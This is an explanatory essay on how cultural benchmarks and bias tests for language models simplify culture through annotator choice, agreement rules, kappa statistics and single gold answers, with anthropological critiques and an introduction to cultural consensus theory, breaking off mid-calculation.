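# How annotation, agreement rules and bias tests oversimplify culture in language-model evaluation

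## How cultural tests for language models are built

Language models are programs that produce text. Developers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. A cultural benchmark scores how a model handles cultural knowledge, norms, values or stereotypes. Its questions may be about what people eat on birthdays or how a pupil should greet a teacher. A bias test is a benchmark that measures whether a model reproduces stereotypes or treats social groups unequally. Two well-known examples are BBQ, which uses question answering, and CrowS-Pairs, which is designed for models that fill in missing words. The makers of a bias test must choose which groups and stereotypes to include.

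Cultural benchmarks exist partly because translating English tests is not enough. Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, reviewed seven multilingual benchmarks and found cultural bias among their main problems. MMLU, a large exam-style test that many developers use, contains questions that rely on knowledge of American history and religion, and these are still about America when translated into Lithuanian. Other benchmarks collect questions and answers locally. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes one for India, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages from 261 local experts, which the company uses to track the progress of its own models. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEND*, put 500 everyday questions to people in 16 countries and regions and then to 16 language models. The models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12%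 on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

That gap matters to anyone in Addis Ababa who uses the models, but how to read it depends on where the right answers for Ethiopia came from. The answer that counts as correct is the gold answer, and the people who write, answer, label or check the items are annotators. Between a way of life and a gold answer lie half a dozen decisions, and each can cause flattening: the loss of real variation, dispute or context within a group when its culture is turned into benchmark items. (Flattening is the central complaint of AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*.) The easiest way to see where it happens is to follow one question from start to finish. "What is the most common gift given to new parents?" comes from INDICA, a benchmark about India by Madhusudan, More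 and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*

### Choosing the group and writing the question

The gift question has no answer until somebody decides whose gifts it is about. Most test makers choose a country, because nationality is easy to record and can serve as a proxy for membership of a cultural group. Other divisions are possible. Myung and colleagues treat North and South Korea separately, although people in both speak Korean, and they list West Java alongside Indonesia, the country it belongs to. Madhusudan and colleagues divide India into five regions. Finer divisions help, but they can still hide differences within each group. Their "South India" includes Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and several other states and territories, and a regional label cannot show whether gifts differ by religion, caste or income.

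Then someone has to word the question. An earlier version read "When visiting new parents, what gift is typically brought?", and the makers changed it to remove ambiguity. The new wording is clearer, but it no longer mentions the visit. A box of sweets from a visiting neighbour fits the old question better than the new one, which also covers whatever the grandparents give. The phrase "the most common gift" also presupposes that one gift is more common than the others.

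Comparing countries further limits how questions can be worded. For *BLEND*, at least two people from each country proposed questions, and the team then removed those that could apply to only one country, because everyone had to answer the same set. A custom that exists in only one place can therefore appear in such a benchmark only as someone's answer to a general question. Automatic scoring also restricts the questions. The guidelines in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) allow only those with short answers that are not lists, because a program has to mark them. They would rule out "It depends on whether it is the first child, and on who is giving", even though that may be the best answer to the gift question.

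### Recruiting annotators and collecting answers

INDICA and BLEND both use five annotators per group, a common panel size. Both teams recruited many of their annotators through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and looked for people who had spent more than half their lives in the place in question. This is a reasonable test of familiarity, but it doesn't make the panel representative. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific may favour Indians who speak English and spend time online. That could leave out people such as village midwives, who probably know more about presents for new parents than most people on the site. IndQA instead relies on specialists, including journalists, linguists and a chess grandmaster. Specialists have deeper knowledge, but the customs they consider proper may differ from what most families do.

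BLEND's annotators could give up to three answers to a question or say that they did not know. Myung and colleagues discarded each "I don't know" and asked someone else, until they had five valid responses or more than five people had said they did not know. On average they received about one "I don't know" per question, and nearly two in Northern Nigeria. Discarding these responses matters because it makes five valid answers about a custom that half the country has never heard of look the same as five about one that everybody knows.

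*The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) told annotators working on one part of the test to mark a question "not applicable" when no clear cultural consensus exists. Each annotator therefore has to guess how everyone else would answer before any answers have been counted. The label can then mean either "we don't give presents to new parents" or "we do, but families differ".

Researchers also have to group free-text answers before counting them. BLEND's reviewers merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", which is harmless. Answers to the gift question are harder to group because bangles are a kind of jewellery. INDICA records "Jewelry" for North India and "Bangles" for South India as different answers, but under a coarser scheme the two regions would have agreed. So the agreement measured in a culture depends partly on how finely researchers group the answers.

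### Applying an agreement rule

Aggregation means turning several annotators' answers into one label or score, most often by majority vote. Many test makers add an agreement rule, which the answers must meet before an item gets a gold answer. INDICA requires at least four of the five annotators in a region to give equivalent answers; otherwise the region gets "N/A" for that question.

Take an invented country where 60% of people say that the usual gift is clothes and 40% say sweets. If five annotators are a random draw from that country, the chance that exactly $k$ of them say clothes is

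$$P(k) = \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{5-k}.$$

If 60% of a country's people would answer "clothes" and 40% "sweets", the chances that exactly three, four or five of five randomly chosen annotators answer "clothes" are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%. A majority vote therefore picks clothes about 68% of the time and records sweets as the country's answer the other 32%. If at least four of the five must agree, clothes passes 33.7% of the time and sweets 8.7%. This stricter rule yields a gold answer in about 42% of cases, and about one in five of those gold answers is the minority's.

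Things improve quickly as the country becomes less divided:

| Split in the country | Majority of five picks the commoner answer | Four-of-five rule yields a gold answer | Share of those gold answers that are the minority's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 68% | 42% | 21% |
| 70/30 | 84% | 56% | 6% |
| 80/20 | 94% | 74% | 1% |
| 90/10 | 99% | 92% | under 0.1% |

The stricter rule produces fewer mistakes but discards more questions, mostly ones on which people differ, so the benchmark makes the country look more uniform than it is. When Madhusudan and colleagues had a language model propose topics, they told it to look for knowledge that at least 70% of a group shares. A question at exactly that level would fail their four-of-five rule 44% of the time (the 70/30 row).

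A larger panel removes most of the luck. With 20 annotators and the same 80% threshold, the 60/40 country would get a gold answer only about 5% of the time, and that answer would almost never be the minority's. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of how sharply annotators divide into camps become steadier as annotators are added, with little further gain beyond about 20 per item. But the calculations above assume random sampling, and a larger panel would not correct for biased recruitment. If the people who say sweets live mostly in cities, and the website recruits mostly in cities, sweets could easily pass any agreement rule.

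Annotators disagree in practice. In *BLEND*, the most popular answer to a question received an average of 3.16 votes out of five.

### Fixing the gold answer and scoring a model

INDICA's gold answers to the gift question are jewellery for the North, bangles for the South, clothes for the East and West, and "Jewelry & sweets" for Central India. One of its tests turns these into a multiple-choice question without naming a region, to see which region's habits a model treats as the Indian default. In the published example, the Central option is only "Sweets", so the test records a model that picks jewellery as favouring the North, although the Central annotators also named jewellery.

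Test makers can also keep the response distribution, meaning the share of the group that gave each answer. Myung and colleagues publish their vote counts but do not use the proportions in their short-answer score. A model's reply is correct if it matches any annotator's answer. In the 60/40 country, both clothes and sweets would usually earn full marks, which seems fair, but an odd reply that only one annotator gave would earn them too. A model that can name only clothes also scores the same as one that can name both gifts.

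INDICA uses a language model to grade free-text answers, with instructions to give full credit to a reply that matches the gold answer and half credit to one that omits details or adds extraneous ones. Suppose the gold answer is "clothes" and the model under test replies "usually clothes, though many families bring sweets". This is the best answer available for the 60/40 country, but the grading model could easily give it only half credit.

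OpenAI grades IndQA with weighted criteria that experts wrote for each question, and a model checks the reply against each criterion. This allows longer and more conditional answers. But OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed, to leave room for improvement. A low score therefore reflects that selection as well as the model's grasp of Indian culture, and OpenAI warns that the filter may put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors.

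### Measuring agreement with kappa

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually report inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often annotators give the same answer. The simplest version is the raw percentage. Its weakness is that people who answer carelessly will also agree some of the time, and if one answer is very common they will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, is

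$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ is the proportion to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two annotators from one country mark 100 statements about local customs as true or false:

| | B: true | B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
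| **A: true** | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| **A: false** | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Two annotators agree on 90 statements out of 100. Each says "true" 93 times, so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 87%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), roughly 0.23, which is poor by the usual conventions. If the annotators instead agreed on 45 true statements and 45 false ones, and disagreed on ten, five each way, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80.

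Kappa is known to be low in some cases even when raters agree on most items. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, construct a case in which 90% raw agreement produces a kappa slightly below zero. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, report a similar result with real raters. Three people classified 57 medical trials by whether the trial assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments, and nearly all the trials assigned individuals. The raters agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04.

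Both papers recommend other statistics that stay closer to the raw agreement figure. That may be right for medical trials, but in the invented table kappa reflects a real disagreement. At least one annotator called 12 of the statements false, and the annotators agreed on only two of those 12. If a benchmark is supposed to catch models that accept false statements about a country, the 90% figure is more misleading than kappa. It is sensible to print the table itself, or at least the share of each label. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these measures, treats agreement as an indicator of reliability that depends on context, and notes that the balance of labels and the number of annotators both affect it.

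INDICA reports a perfect kappa of 1.0, but this measures agreement between two researchers on whether four of the five answers matched, not how far Indians agree on gifts. Even a high kappa among the annotators themselves would not show that their answer is correct. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that annotators can agree because they share the same mistaken assumption. Some of the ten researchers interviewed for the paper said they aimed for high agreement anyway, because outsiders expect to see it.

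### Error, ambiguity and cultural difference

Suppose five annotators are asked what gift people bring for a birth, and three answer clothes and two answer sweets. This split has at least three possible explanations. The two may have made an error, for instance by answering for the naming ceremony instead of the birth. The question may be ambiguous, so that three annotators thought of gifts from relatives and two thought of gifts from colleagues, and all five would agree if the form named the giver. Or families in that country may really differ in what they bring. The split reflects a fact about the culture only in the last case, but a majority vote treats all three cases the same way.

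Harvey and colleagues suggest retraining or feedback for annotators who did not follow instructions, and better instructions where the existing ones leave the answer open. Neither remedy will remove a real difference between families, nor should it. These causes of disagreement can also overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that people from different groups may resolve the same ambiguous wording in systematically different ways, so that their disagreement reflects both the ambiguity and a cultural difference.

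The share of disagreement that is due to error probably varies a lot from task to task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. These were judgments of preference, so the figure may not apply to questions about custom, but it is a reason not to assume that an annotator who disagrees with the others has made a mistake.

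An inexpensive way to check for careless answers is to ask the same person the same question again some weeks later. Someone who misread the form will often change their answer, while someone whose family has always brought sweets will say sweets again. A stable answer makes carelessness less likely, but it doesn't rule out ambiguity, since a person may read a vague question the same way twice. Researchers rarely run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a measurement.

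## The anthropological argument against single cultural answers

Many anthropologists think a culture has no single set of correct answers. They would object to choosing one answer as correct even if a benchmark's makers had removed every careless answer and vague question, and the only disagreement left was between families who really do bring different things to new parents.

This objection reached language-model research mostly through position papers, which argue for a view and report little new data. One of them goes through existing benchmarks by name: the published version of *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, for which AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) read 20 benchmarks that they had picked by hand. Set out as premises, their argument runs roughly like this:

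1. A culture is not a stock of facts or attitudes that all members of a group share. People make it and dispute it in particular situations, and it changes.
2. A benchmark has to turn culture into items that somebody can score. Most prominent benchmarks do this by treating it as facts to recall or attitudes to survey.
3. The usual ways of collecting and scoring these items throw away variation, dispute and context.
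4. A model needs what they throw away in order to respond well to people, so a high score is weak evidence of cultural competence.

The claim about the nature of culture comes from anthropology. Anyone can check the claims about benchmarks against the benchmarks. Whether the loss makes scores misleading depends on how models behave with real users, and AlKhamissi and colleagues have no data of their own on that behavior.

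### What anthropologists mean by culture

In his 1973 essay *Thick Description*, the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, but only the second boy has winked. According to Literariness' *Cultural Anthropology of Clifford Geertz* (2017), Geertz used the example to distinguish thin description, which records the physical behaviour, from thick description, which conveys what the behaviour means to the people involved.

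The gold answer to the gift question, "clothes", is a thin description. The same baby clothes could be a friend's congratulations, the return of an earlier present, or a grandmother's comment on how the child is dressed. A model that outputs "clothes" has identified the object but not what giving it means, just as describing a wink as an eyelid movement leaves out its meaning. Geertz was also wary of counting cultural traits. He called cultural analysis "intrinsically incomplete" and, in a passage quoted by the blog Cultural Studies Now (2017), described turning culture into traits and counting them as one way of escaping that fact.

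Geertz's example of the wink supports the complaint that short answers strip out context, but it doesn't show that people in a group disagree. If anything, it lends test makers some support by assuming that people in a group share a code, since the wink works only if both boys already know what it means.

On disagreement, the critics draw on Lila Abu-Lughod, who began fieldwork with the Awlad 'Ali Bedouin of Egypt's Western Desert in 1978. Her 1991 essay "Writing Against Culture" (in Spanish translation, Abu-Lughod, in *Escribir contra la cultura*) starts from feminists and "halfies", people whose national or cultural identity is mixed through migration, foreign education or parentage. Both groups blur the line between the anthropologist's "self" and the "other" under study. She calls culture "the essential tool for making other" (quoted in Sheedy, 2023, in *Lila Abu-Lughod*). Anthropologists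 who explain the differences between groups also help to produce them, because their writing makes the separation seem obvious.

The blog post *(How) Can one conduct research "against culture"?* (2010) quotes Abu-Lughod's list of what the word "culture" implies: "coherence, timelessness, and discreteness". Using one gold answer per country implies all three, because it gives the whole group a single answer, fixes that answer on the day of collection, and gives the next country a separate one. Abu-Lughod's remedy was to write about particular people. Her book *Writing Women's Worlds* follows a few individuals closely and, as the reviewer for MERIP (1995) noted, pointedly avoids conclusions about Bedouin culture, so it would be hard to derive even one benchmark item from it.

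In *Beyond "Culture"*, Gupta and Ferguson (1992) argue against equating countries with cultures. World maps give each country its own colour, and people talk as if each country also had its own culture, so that a tourist goes to Thailand to experience "Thai culture". Gupta and Ferguson use the term "national habit" for treating the link between citizens and their territory as natural. Some people are hard to assign to one national culture, such as farm workers who spend half the year in Mexico and half in the United States. Gupta and Ferguson also quote a young white reggae fan from Balsall Heath in Birmingham, half Scottish and half Irish, who grew up among Jamaican and Pakistani neighbours and no longer believed that there was any such thing as England. In their view, people who use terms like "subculture" acknowledge this variety but still don't examine the link between culture and place.

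Under the residence rule that BLEND and INDICA share, a farm worker who had spent half of every year since birth in each of two countries would qualify for neither country's panel.

Gupta and Ferguson also argue that as actual places become more mixed, the idea of distinct homelands may matter more to people, a point benchmark critics seldom repeat. "Englishness" is a bad description of Balsall Heath, but people there and elsewhere still think in terms of it, so a model without that concept would miss a real part of how they think.

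### Four framings and six faults

AlKhamissi and colleagues sort benchmarks by the idea of culture each is built on. *Culture as knowledge* means facts to recall, such as foods and holidays. *Culture as preference* means shared moral or social attitudes, usually taken from surveys or combined ratings. *Culture as dynamics* means what people do in a given situation, in front of a given audience. *Culture as bias*, a category they added specifically for language-model tests, covers stereotypes.

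Each framing would turn the gift question into a different test. A knowledge item asks what people bring, and a preference item asks whether it is rude to arrive empty-handed. A dynamics item might test what the model advises a user who explains that the baby is his boss's third and that the boss gave him nothing last year. A bias item could mention two families, one of them immigrants, and test whether the model assumes without evidence which one brought the cheap present. By the paper's count, most prominent benchmarks test only knowledge and preference. The paper recommends that future ones combine all four.

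They then list six faults and show in a table which benchmarks have each one. The last column below is based on that table, but leaves out a row that is not a benchmark and adds three ticks that the paper's text implies.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Ticks in the published table (21 rows) | Ticks after correction (20 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform skew | Material from Reddit, X or Wikipedia over-represents Western, male, urban people | 20 | 19 |
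| Nation as culture | A country stands in for a culture | 6 | 6 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people speak for a whole group | 16 | 17 |
| Survey formats | A moral judgment becomes yes or no, or a point on a scale | 7 | 7 |
| Assumed consensus | The most common judgment becomes the correct one | 6 | 6 |
| Missing context | Questions omit history, relationships and tone | 4 | 6 |

SeaExam, which is built from Southeast Asian school exams, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Social Chemistry 101, a large collection of everyday moral judgments, includes explanations that show people reasoning in different ways, but still trains models on the most common answers. Moral Bench relies on a theory of morality that psychologists built from largely Western samples, and treats that theory's categories as universal.

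The complaint about annotators concerns both their number and their positionality, meaning how a person's social position shapes what they notice and how they judge it. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that annotators report their own relationship with a tradition rather than the whole tradition. A woman who teaches catechism and her brother who left the Church would describe Lent differently, though both would be well informed. Hiring more annotators helps with this only if someone also records who they are.

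### Checking the table against the text

The table is unreliable. Its extra row is CoCo-LM, which the paper's appendix describes as a "pretraining objective", a method for training language models. The paper still gives it as an example of culture as dynamics and ticks it for platform skew.

Other entries in the table conflict with the paper's text. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that BBQ presents stereotypes without their social history and that CASA, a test of web-browsing agents, assumes universal norms, yet they don't tick either benchmark for missing context. They name LLM-GLOBE, a test of cultural values, among the benchmarks that use a few annotators to represent a group, but don't tick it for that problem. They describe NormAd as covering etiquette in 75 countries but don't tick it for treating nations as cultures. They may have a reason for this last omission, but they don't give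 one. Their 2025 preprint has the same table, so they did not correct the errors before publication.

Some descriptions are also inconsistent. The main text describes X-FACTR as a fill-in-the-blanks test in 23 languages, but the appendix describes it as a fact-checking test in 25 languages. For CASA, the appendix cites an unrelated paper about judging whether arguments are sufficient. It describes BLEND as "factual question–answer pairs" and a little later as "realistic conversational scenarios". Only the first description fits the short everyday questions that BLEND's annotators were asked.

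These slips are easy to fix. A bigger problem is that nobody could reproduce the table, because the authors give no rule for awarding a tick and don't report whether a second reader would have given the same ones. They define platform skew by reference to sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, but they tick it for BBQ, whose makers call it "hand-built", and for SeaExam, which comes from exams. Both may well be skewed in some other way, but the platform-skew column has ticks in 20 of its 21 rows, so it can't help readers tell a better benchmark from a worse one.

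The counts are therefore unreliable, but the specific criticisms still hold. A reader can confirm that SeaExam merges three countries without relying on the table's ticks. The counts would not have generalised anyway, because the published version claims no statistical representativeness, although the preprint had described the selection as "more holistic and representative". The published version also drops the preprint's praise of Social Chemistry 101 for keeping graded judgments, which was hard to reconcile with the criticism of it for relying on majority votes. Even taken at face value, the table marks only 6 of the 20 benchmarks as assuming consensus, fewer than the paper's rhetoric suggests.

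*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) gives better numbers on how widely researchers recognise these problems. It reviews the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Of these papers, 36% used nationality to draw cultural boundaries, and 28% described their proxy for culture as too coarse to capture variation within the group. Another 12% listed the concern that a fixed dataset cannot reflect a culture as it changes. These figures count only acknowledged limitations, so the problems could be much more common. Still, they show that critics and test makers already agree on a good deal.

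### Stereotypes and hidden assumptions

Several research teams collect cultural knowledge by searching online discussion for statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". Zhou and colleagues go further than the six faults and argue that such a search can only find stereotypes.

The argument uses *indexicality*, a term from linguistics for the way a sign points to a social meaning. Saying "pop" instead of "soda" points to the American Midwest, whether or not anyone has noticed the association. Once people do notice it, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes a piece of cultural knowledge that people repeat, joke about and sometimes get wrong. Online discussion consists of this kind of knowledge, so a dataset built from it reflects the outlook of whoever was posting, perhaps a visitor describing culture shock, and leaves out customs so ordinary that nobody remarks on them.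 Reputations can also persist after the conditions that produced them have changed. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that once pointed to an immigrant working class, although many residents now work in health care and higher education.

"Only stereotypes" is a bit strong. Midwesterners often do say "pop", and Zhou and colleagues accept that such associations stay useful because they grew out of real usage. Their argument does not establish how often mined statements are outdated or false, which is an empirical question. It also applies less directly to benchmarks built by asking people about their own lives, though the wording of the questions still matters. An annotator asked "What is the most common gift given to new parents?" has to describe what other people do, and may find it easiest to repeat what the custom is reputed to be. Asking "What did you last bring?"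 would get closer to what people actually do.

Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, extend the argument to tests that aren't labelled cultural. They cite an analysis in which 28% of MMLU's questions needed culturally sensitive knowledge, enough to change the ranking of models. Everyday tasks also make cultural demands, which a question about Korean food with a gold answer would not test. In Korea, an email to a superior typically opens with a remark about the weather and good wishes, so a brisk, clear email would be a poor one. They also quote a Korean user who felt a bit offended when ChatGPT began to answer in informal speech.

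They also point to a weakness in marking each reply against a reference answer. Models asked about West Java kept mentioning seblak, a spicy local dish. Any one of those replies might pass, and a reader would notice how narrow they are only by reading them together.

The MMLU figure is stronger evidence here than the single forum post, which is an illustration. The recommendation to examine every evaluation choice for cultural assumptions is also hard to follow, because no team has time to examine them all and the argument includes little guidance on which to examine first. Oh and colleagues say that knowledge of cultural facts is important and that existing tests are useful for comparing models' general abilities, and they do not want to abolish ordinary benchmarks.

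### In defence of simplification

If the analysis of a culture is never complete, as Geertz held, then every cultural benchmark leaves something out, even one with long scenarios and dozens of local advisers. Criticizing a benchmark for simplifying is therefore of little use unless the critic also explains what it omits and why that matters for how people use the score.

Zhou and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the field, develop this into a workable defence. Software companies have long practised *localization*, which means adapting a product to a particular market, without settling what culture is. A website that offers an interface in "Spanish" rarely lets users choose a regional variety. That choice is political as well as practical, but everyone can see it. Similarly, the developers of a recipe app can test whether a model suggests sensible local substitutes for an ingredient.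 For a health-care chatbot, it may be more useful to group patients by medical literacy than by nationality. Zhou and colleagues also mention shopping agents that must not buy food forbidden by a religion, and a test with fixed answers seems suitable for the basic dietary rules.

This defence works for narrow claims, but it does little to support a developer who collects one answer per country about gifts and birthdays, averages the results and concludes that a model has cultural competence.

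Another reply is that people do share a lot. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, some anthropologists objected that classical anthropologists had never held the crude version of "culture" that critics were attacking. One of the objectors, Christoph Brumann, wanted to keep the word for the clusters of common concepts, emotions and practices that arise when people interact regularly, as long as nobody confused culture with ethnicity or assumed that it passes unchanged from one generation to the next. AlKhamissi and colleagues present anthropology as more united on this than it is.

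Brumann's argument only partly supports benchmark makers. An item beginning "In Chinese culture" implies something close to the crude version of the concept that anthropologists disowned. If culture arises from regular interaction, his definition fits a village or a profession more easily than a country of a billion people, most of whom will never meet. Countries do make some knowledge common through schools, laws and currency, so a national label should work well for questions about school terms or banknotes and less well for questions about what families decide at home. Researchers can test this by comparing agreement across topics, for example with cultural consensus theory, a mathematical model that infers shared answers from patterns of agreement.

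The last reply is that rejecting every grouping leaves nothing to measure. Critics who say a majority vote hides a minority have to specify which minority, and "women", "the young", "people from Kerala", "feminists" and "halfies" are all groups too. Without national labels, nobody could have found the gap between the United States and Ethiopia in BLEND's scores, and users in Ethiopia would be worse off for not knowing about it. The critics mostly accept this. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that the nation can remain useful as one layer of identity among several.

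Adding layers leaves fewer annotators in each group, a problem they do not discuss. If a test maker splits a panel of 25 annotators from one country by five regions, two sexes and two generations, the 20 resulting groups have little more than one person each on average. The test maker no longer treats the nation as a single culture, but now relies on one young woman to represent all young women in the country's east. Unless the budget also grows, fixing one of the six faults makes another worse.

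### Questions that argument cannot settle

Parts of the argument follow from a benchmark's design, so they need no experiment and hold for every benchmark built the same way. A majority vote produces the same label from a three-to-two split as from five identical answers, so nobody can recover the disagreement from the label. A single gold answer for a whole country can't show how its regions differ. A dataset of remarks about a culture will not contain what its members find too obvious to say.

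The anthropological argument does not establish how much information a single cultural answer loses. Anthropologists have good grounds for saying that people within a country differ, but a test maker cannot infer from this whether they differ more about birth gifts than about funerals, or whether the differences within India are large compared with those between India and Ethiopia. If the differences within a country are comparatively small, a national label loses little information. Even if dispute is a normal part of cultural life, any particular three-to-two split may not be cultural. Test makers also cannot predict from argument alone how scores would change if they kept the disagreement. The models' ranking might change, or every model might lose about the same number of points.

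The argument's most important premise is that better benchmarks would lead to models that treat people better. AlKhamissi and colleagues say they did not study this. Testing it would require comparing models in use, for example in classrooms or clinics, to see whether the ones that did well on a richer test also served people better there.

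## A mathematical theory of when agreement shows shared culture

Researchers can test, up to a point, whether a group shares one set of answers, even without an answer key. Tennis players agree with one another about the rules of tennis more than non-players do, because players draw on the same knowledge while non-players guess in different directions. Agreement is therefore evidence of knowledge. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed this observation into cultural consensus theory for use in anthropological fieldwork, where informants contradict one another and there is no answer key. Anyone building a cultural benchmark faces the same problem.

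An earlier study had encouraged them. The anthropologist J. S. Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them what kind of manioc each plant was. Those who agreed most with the other informants also gave the most consistent answers when he repeated the test.

### From matches to competence

The theory makes three assumptions. *Common truth* means that each question has one answer that is correct in the culture, and that this answer is the same for all informants. *Independence* means that informants answer separately, so their answers match only because of what they know or by luck. *Equal difficulty* means that an informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. Most questionnaires violate this last assumption, but Romney and colleagues report that even fairly large violations did little harm in their simulations.

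An informant's competence, $D$, is their chance of knowing the answer. Someone who doesn't know picks one of the $L$ options at random, so the overall chance of a correct answer is $D + (1-D)/L$.

Take two informants, Ana with a competence of 0.7 and Ben with 0.6, and a question with four options. They can give the same answer in four ways:

- Both know it: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.
- Ana knows it and Ben guesses it: 0.7 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.07.
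- Ben knows it and Ana guesses it: 0.6 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.045.
- Neither knows it and they happen to guess the same option, right or wrong: 0.3 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.03.

The total is 0.565. With symbols in place of the numbers, the last three terms combine and the chance of a match is

$$P(\text{match}) = D_iD_j + \frac{1 - D_iD_j}{L}.$$

A researcher can observe how often Ana and Ben match but not what either of them knows, so the useful step is to run the formula backwards. If $M$ is the observed share of matches,

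$$D_iD_j = \frac{LM - 1}{L - 1},$$

which for 0.565 gives back 0.42. This corrected agreement has the same form as kappa, with chance agreement fixed at $1/L$. The fixed value is only right if people who guess have no favourite option. In the earlier table of 100 true-or-false statements, two annotators agreed 90 times, mostly by calling nearly everything true. The formula gives them a corrected agreement of 0.80, where Cohen's kappa gave 0.23. Romney and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a version based on covariance when informants may lean towards one option.

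The corrected agreement between two informants gives only the product of their competences. A third informant, Carla, adds two more products. If the corrected agreement is 0.42 for Ana and Ben, 0.35 for Ana and Carla and 0.30 for Ben and Carla, then Ana's competence squared is 0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30 = 0.49. So Ana's competence is 0.7, Ben's is 0.6 and Carla's is 0.5, all calculated without an answer key. Larger groups give more equations than unknowns, and because of sampling error, no set of competences satisfies all the equations exactly. A computer then finds the competences that fit best using a form of factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few underlying quantities that explain a table of correlations.

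To test this, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a true-or-false quiz of 40 general-knowledge questions whose answers the researchers knew. They estimated each student's competence once from the pattern of agreement and once by marking the quiz. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.93.

### From competence to answers

Once competences are available, the theory weights each person's vote. For true-or-false questions the weight is

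$$\ln\frac{1 + D}{1 - D},$$

which is 2.94 for a competence of 0.9, 1.10 for 0.5 and 0.41 for 0.2. One very knowledgeable informant therefore outvotes two middling ones, but not three.

Weighting helps most with small groups. Romney and colleagues picked four of the 41 students, two good and two poor, and recovered 37 of the 40 answers from those four alone. The four had split two against two on ten questions, so a majority vote could not settle them, but weighting got seven of the ten right. With all 41 students, the method missed only one question, because most of the students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. That is an error on a quiz, but on a question about custom, what nearly everyone believes may be as close to a correct answer as there is.

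The paper's table of sample sizes is the part that matters most for test makers. These are some of its figures for true-or-false questions, with the aim of settling at least 95% of them:

| Average competence | Informants needed for 95% confidence in each answer | Informants needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 9 |

The figures stop at 0.5 because, below that, the theory's assumptions probably don't hold.

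Under this theory, the usual panel of five with a four-out-of-five rule looks reliable. If each annotator has a competence of 0.7, an answer that at least four of them give to a two-option question is correct with a probability above 99%, and at least four would agree on about 84% of questions. But the calculation assumes common truth. In the invented country where 60% of families give clothes and 40% give sweets, nobody is guessing, yet the theory treats an annotator who says "sweets" as someone who didn't know the answer was "clothes".

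### Checking for a single answer key

Romney and colleagues included a check on the assumption of common truth. If there is one answer key, the corrected agreement between any two people is the product of their competences, so a single list of competences can reproduce the whole table of agreements. If there are two keys, a single list can't. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern one list can account for, and the second measures how much another list would add. Romney and colleagues look for a first eigenvalue several times the second, with the rest small and every competence positive. In the students' quiz, the first two were 13.95 and 2.71.

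Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, lists the criteria as researchers came to apply them: a first eigenvalue at least three times the second, a reasonably high average competence and no negative competences. The documentation of *Romney*, a software package for the classical analysis, still lists similar criteria: a first eigenvalue much larger than the second and "mostly" positive competences.

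The check can clearly show that informants do not share a set of beliefs. Susan Weller had asked people in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. For their answers about which diseases are contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the next for 8%, average competence was 0.82, and the model classified every disease with near certainty. She had also asked which diseases need "hot" medicines and which need "cold" ones, a distinction that many writers had described as a shared Latin American belief. For those answers, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20% of the variance, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the first. Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 12 informants who had positive values, and it failed again. They concluded that these informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold. A benchmark maker who took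 a majority vote on the same answers would have produced a gold answer for nearly every disease.

### How a minority passes the check

The ratio is much better at detecting an even split than a lopsided one. Suppose a country has two groups, and everyone knows their own group's customs perfectly. Within a group the corrected agreement is 1. Between the groups it is 0.2, which for true-or-false questions means that they give the same answer to 60 out of 100. With two people from each group, the table of agreements is

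$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 1 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 1\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

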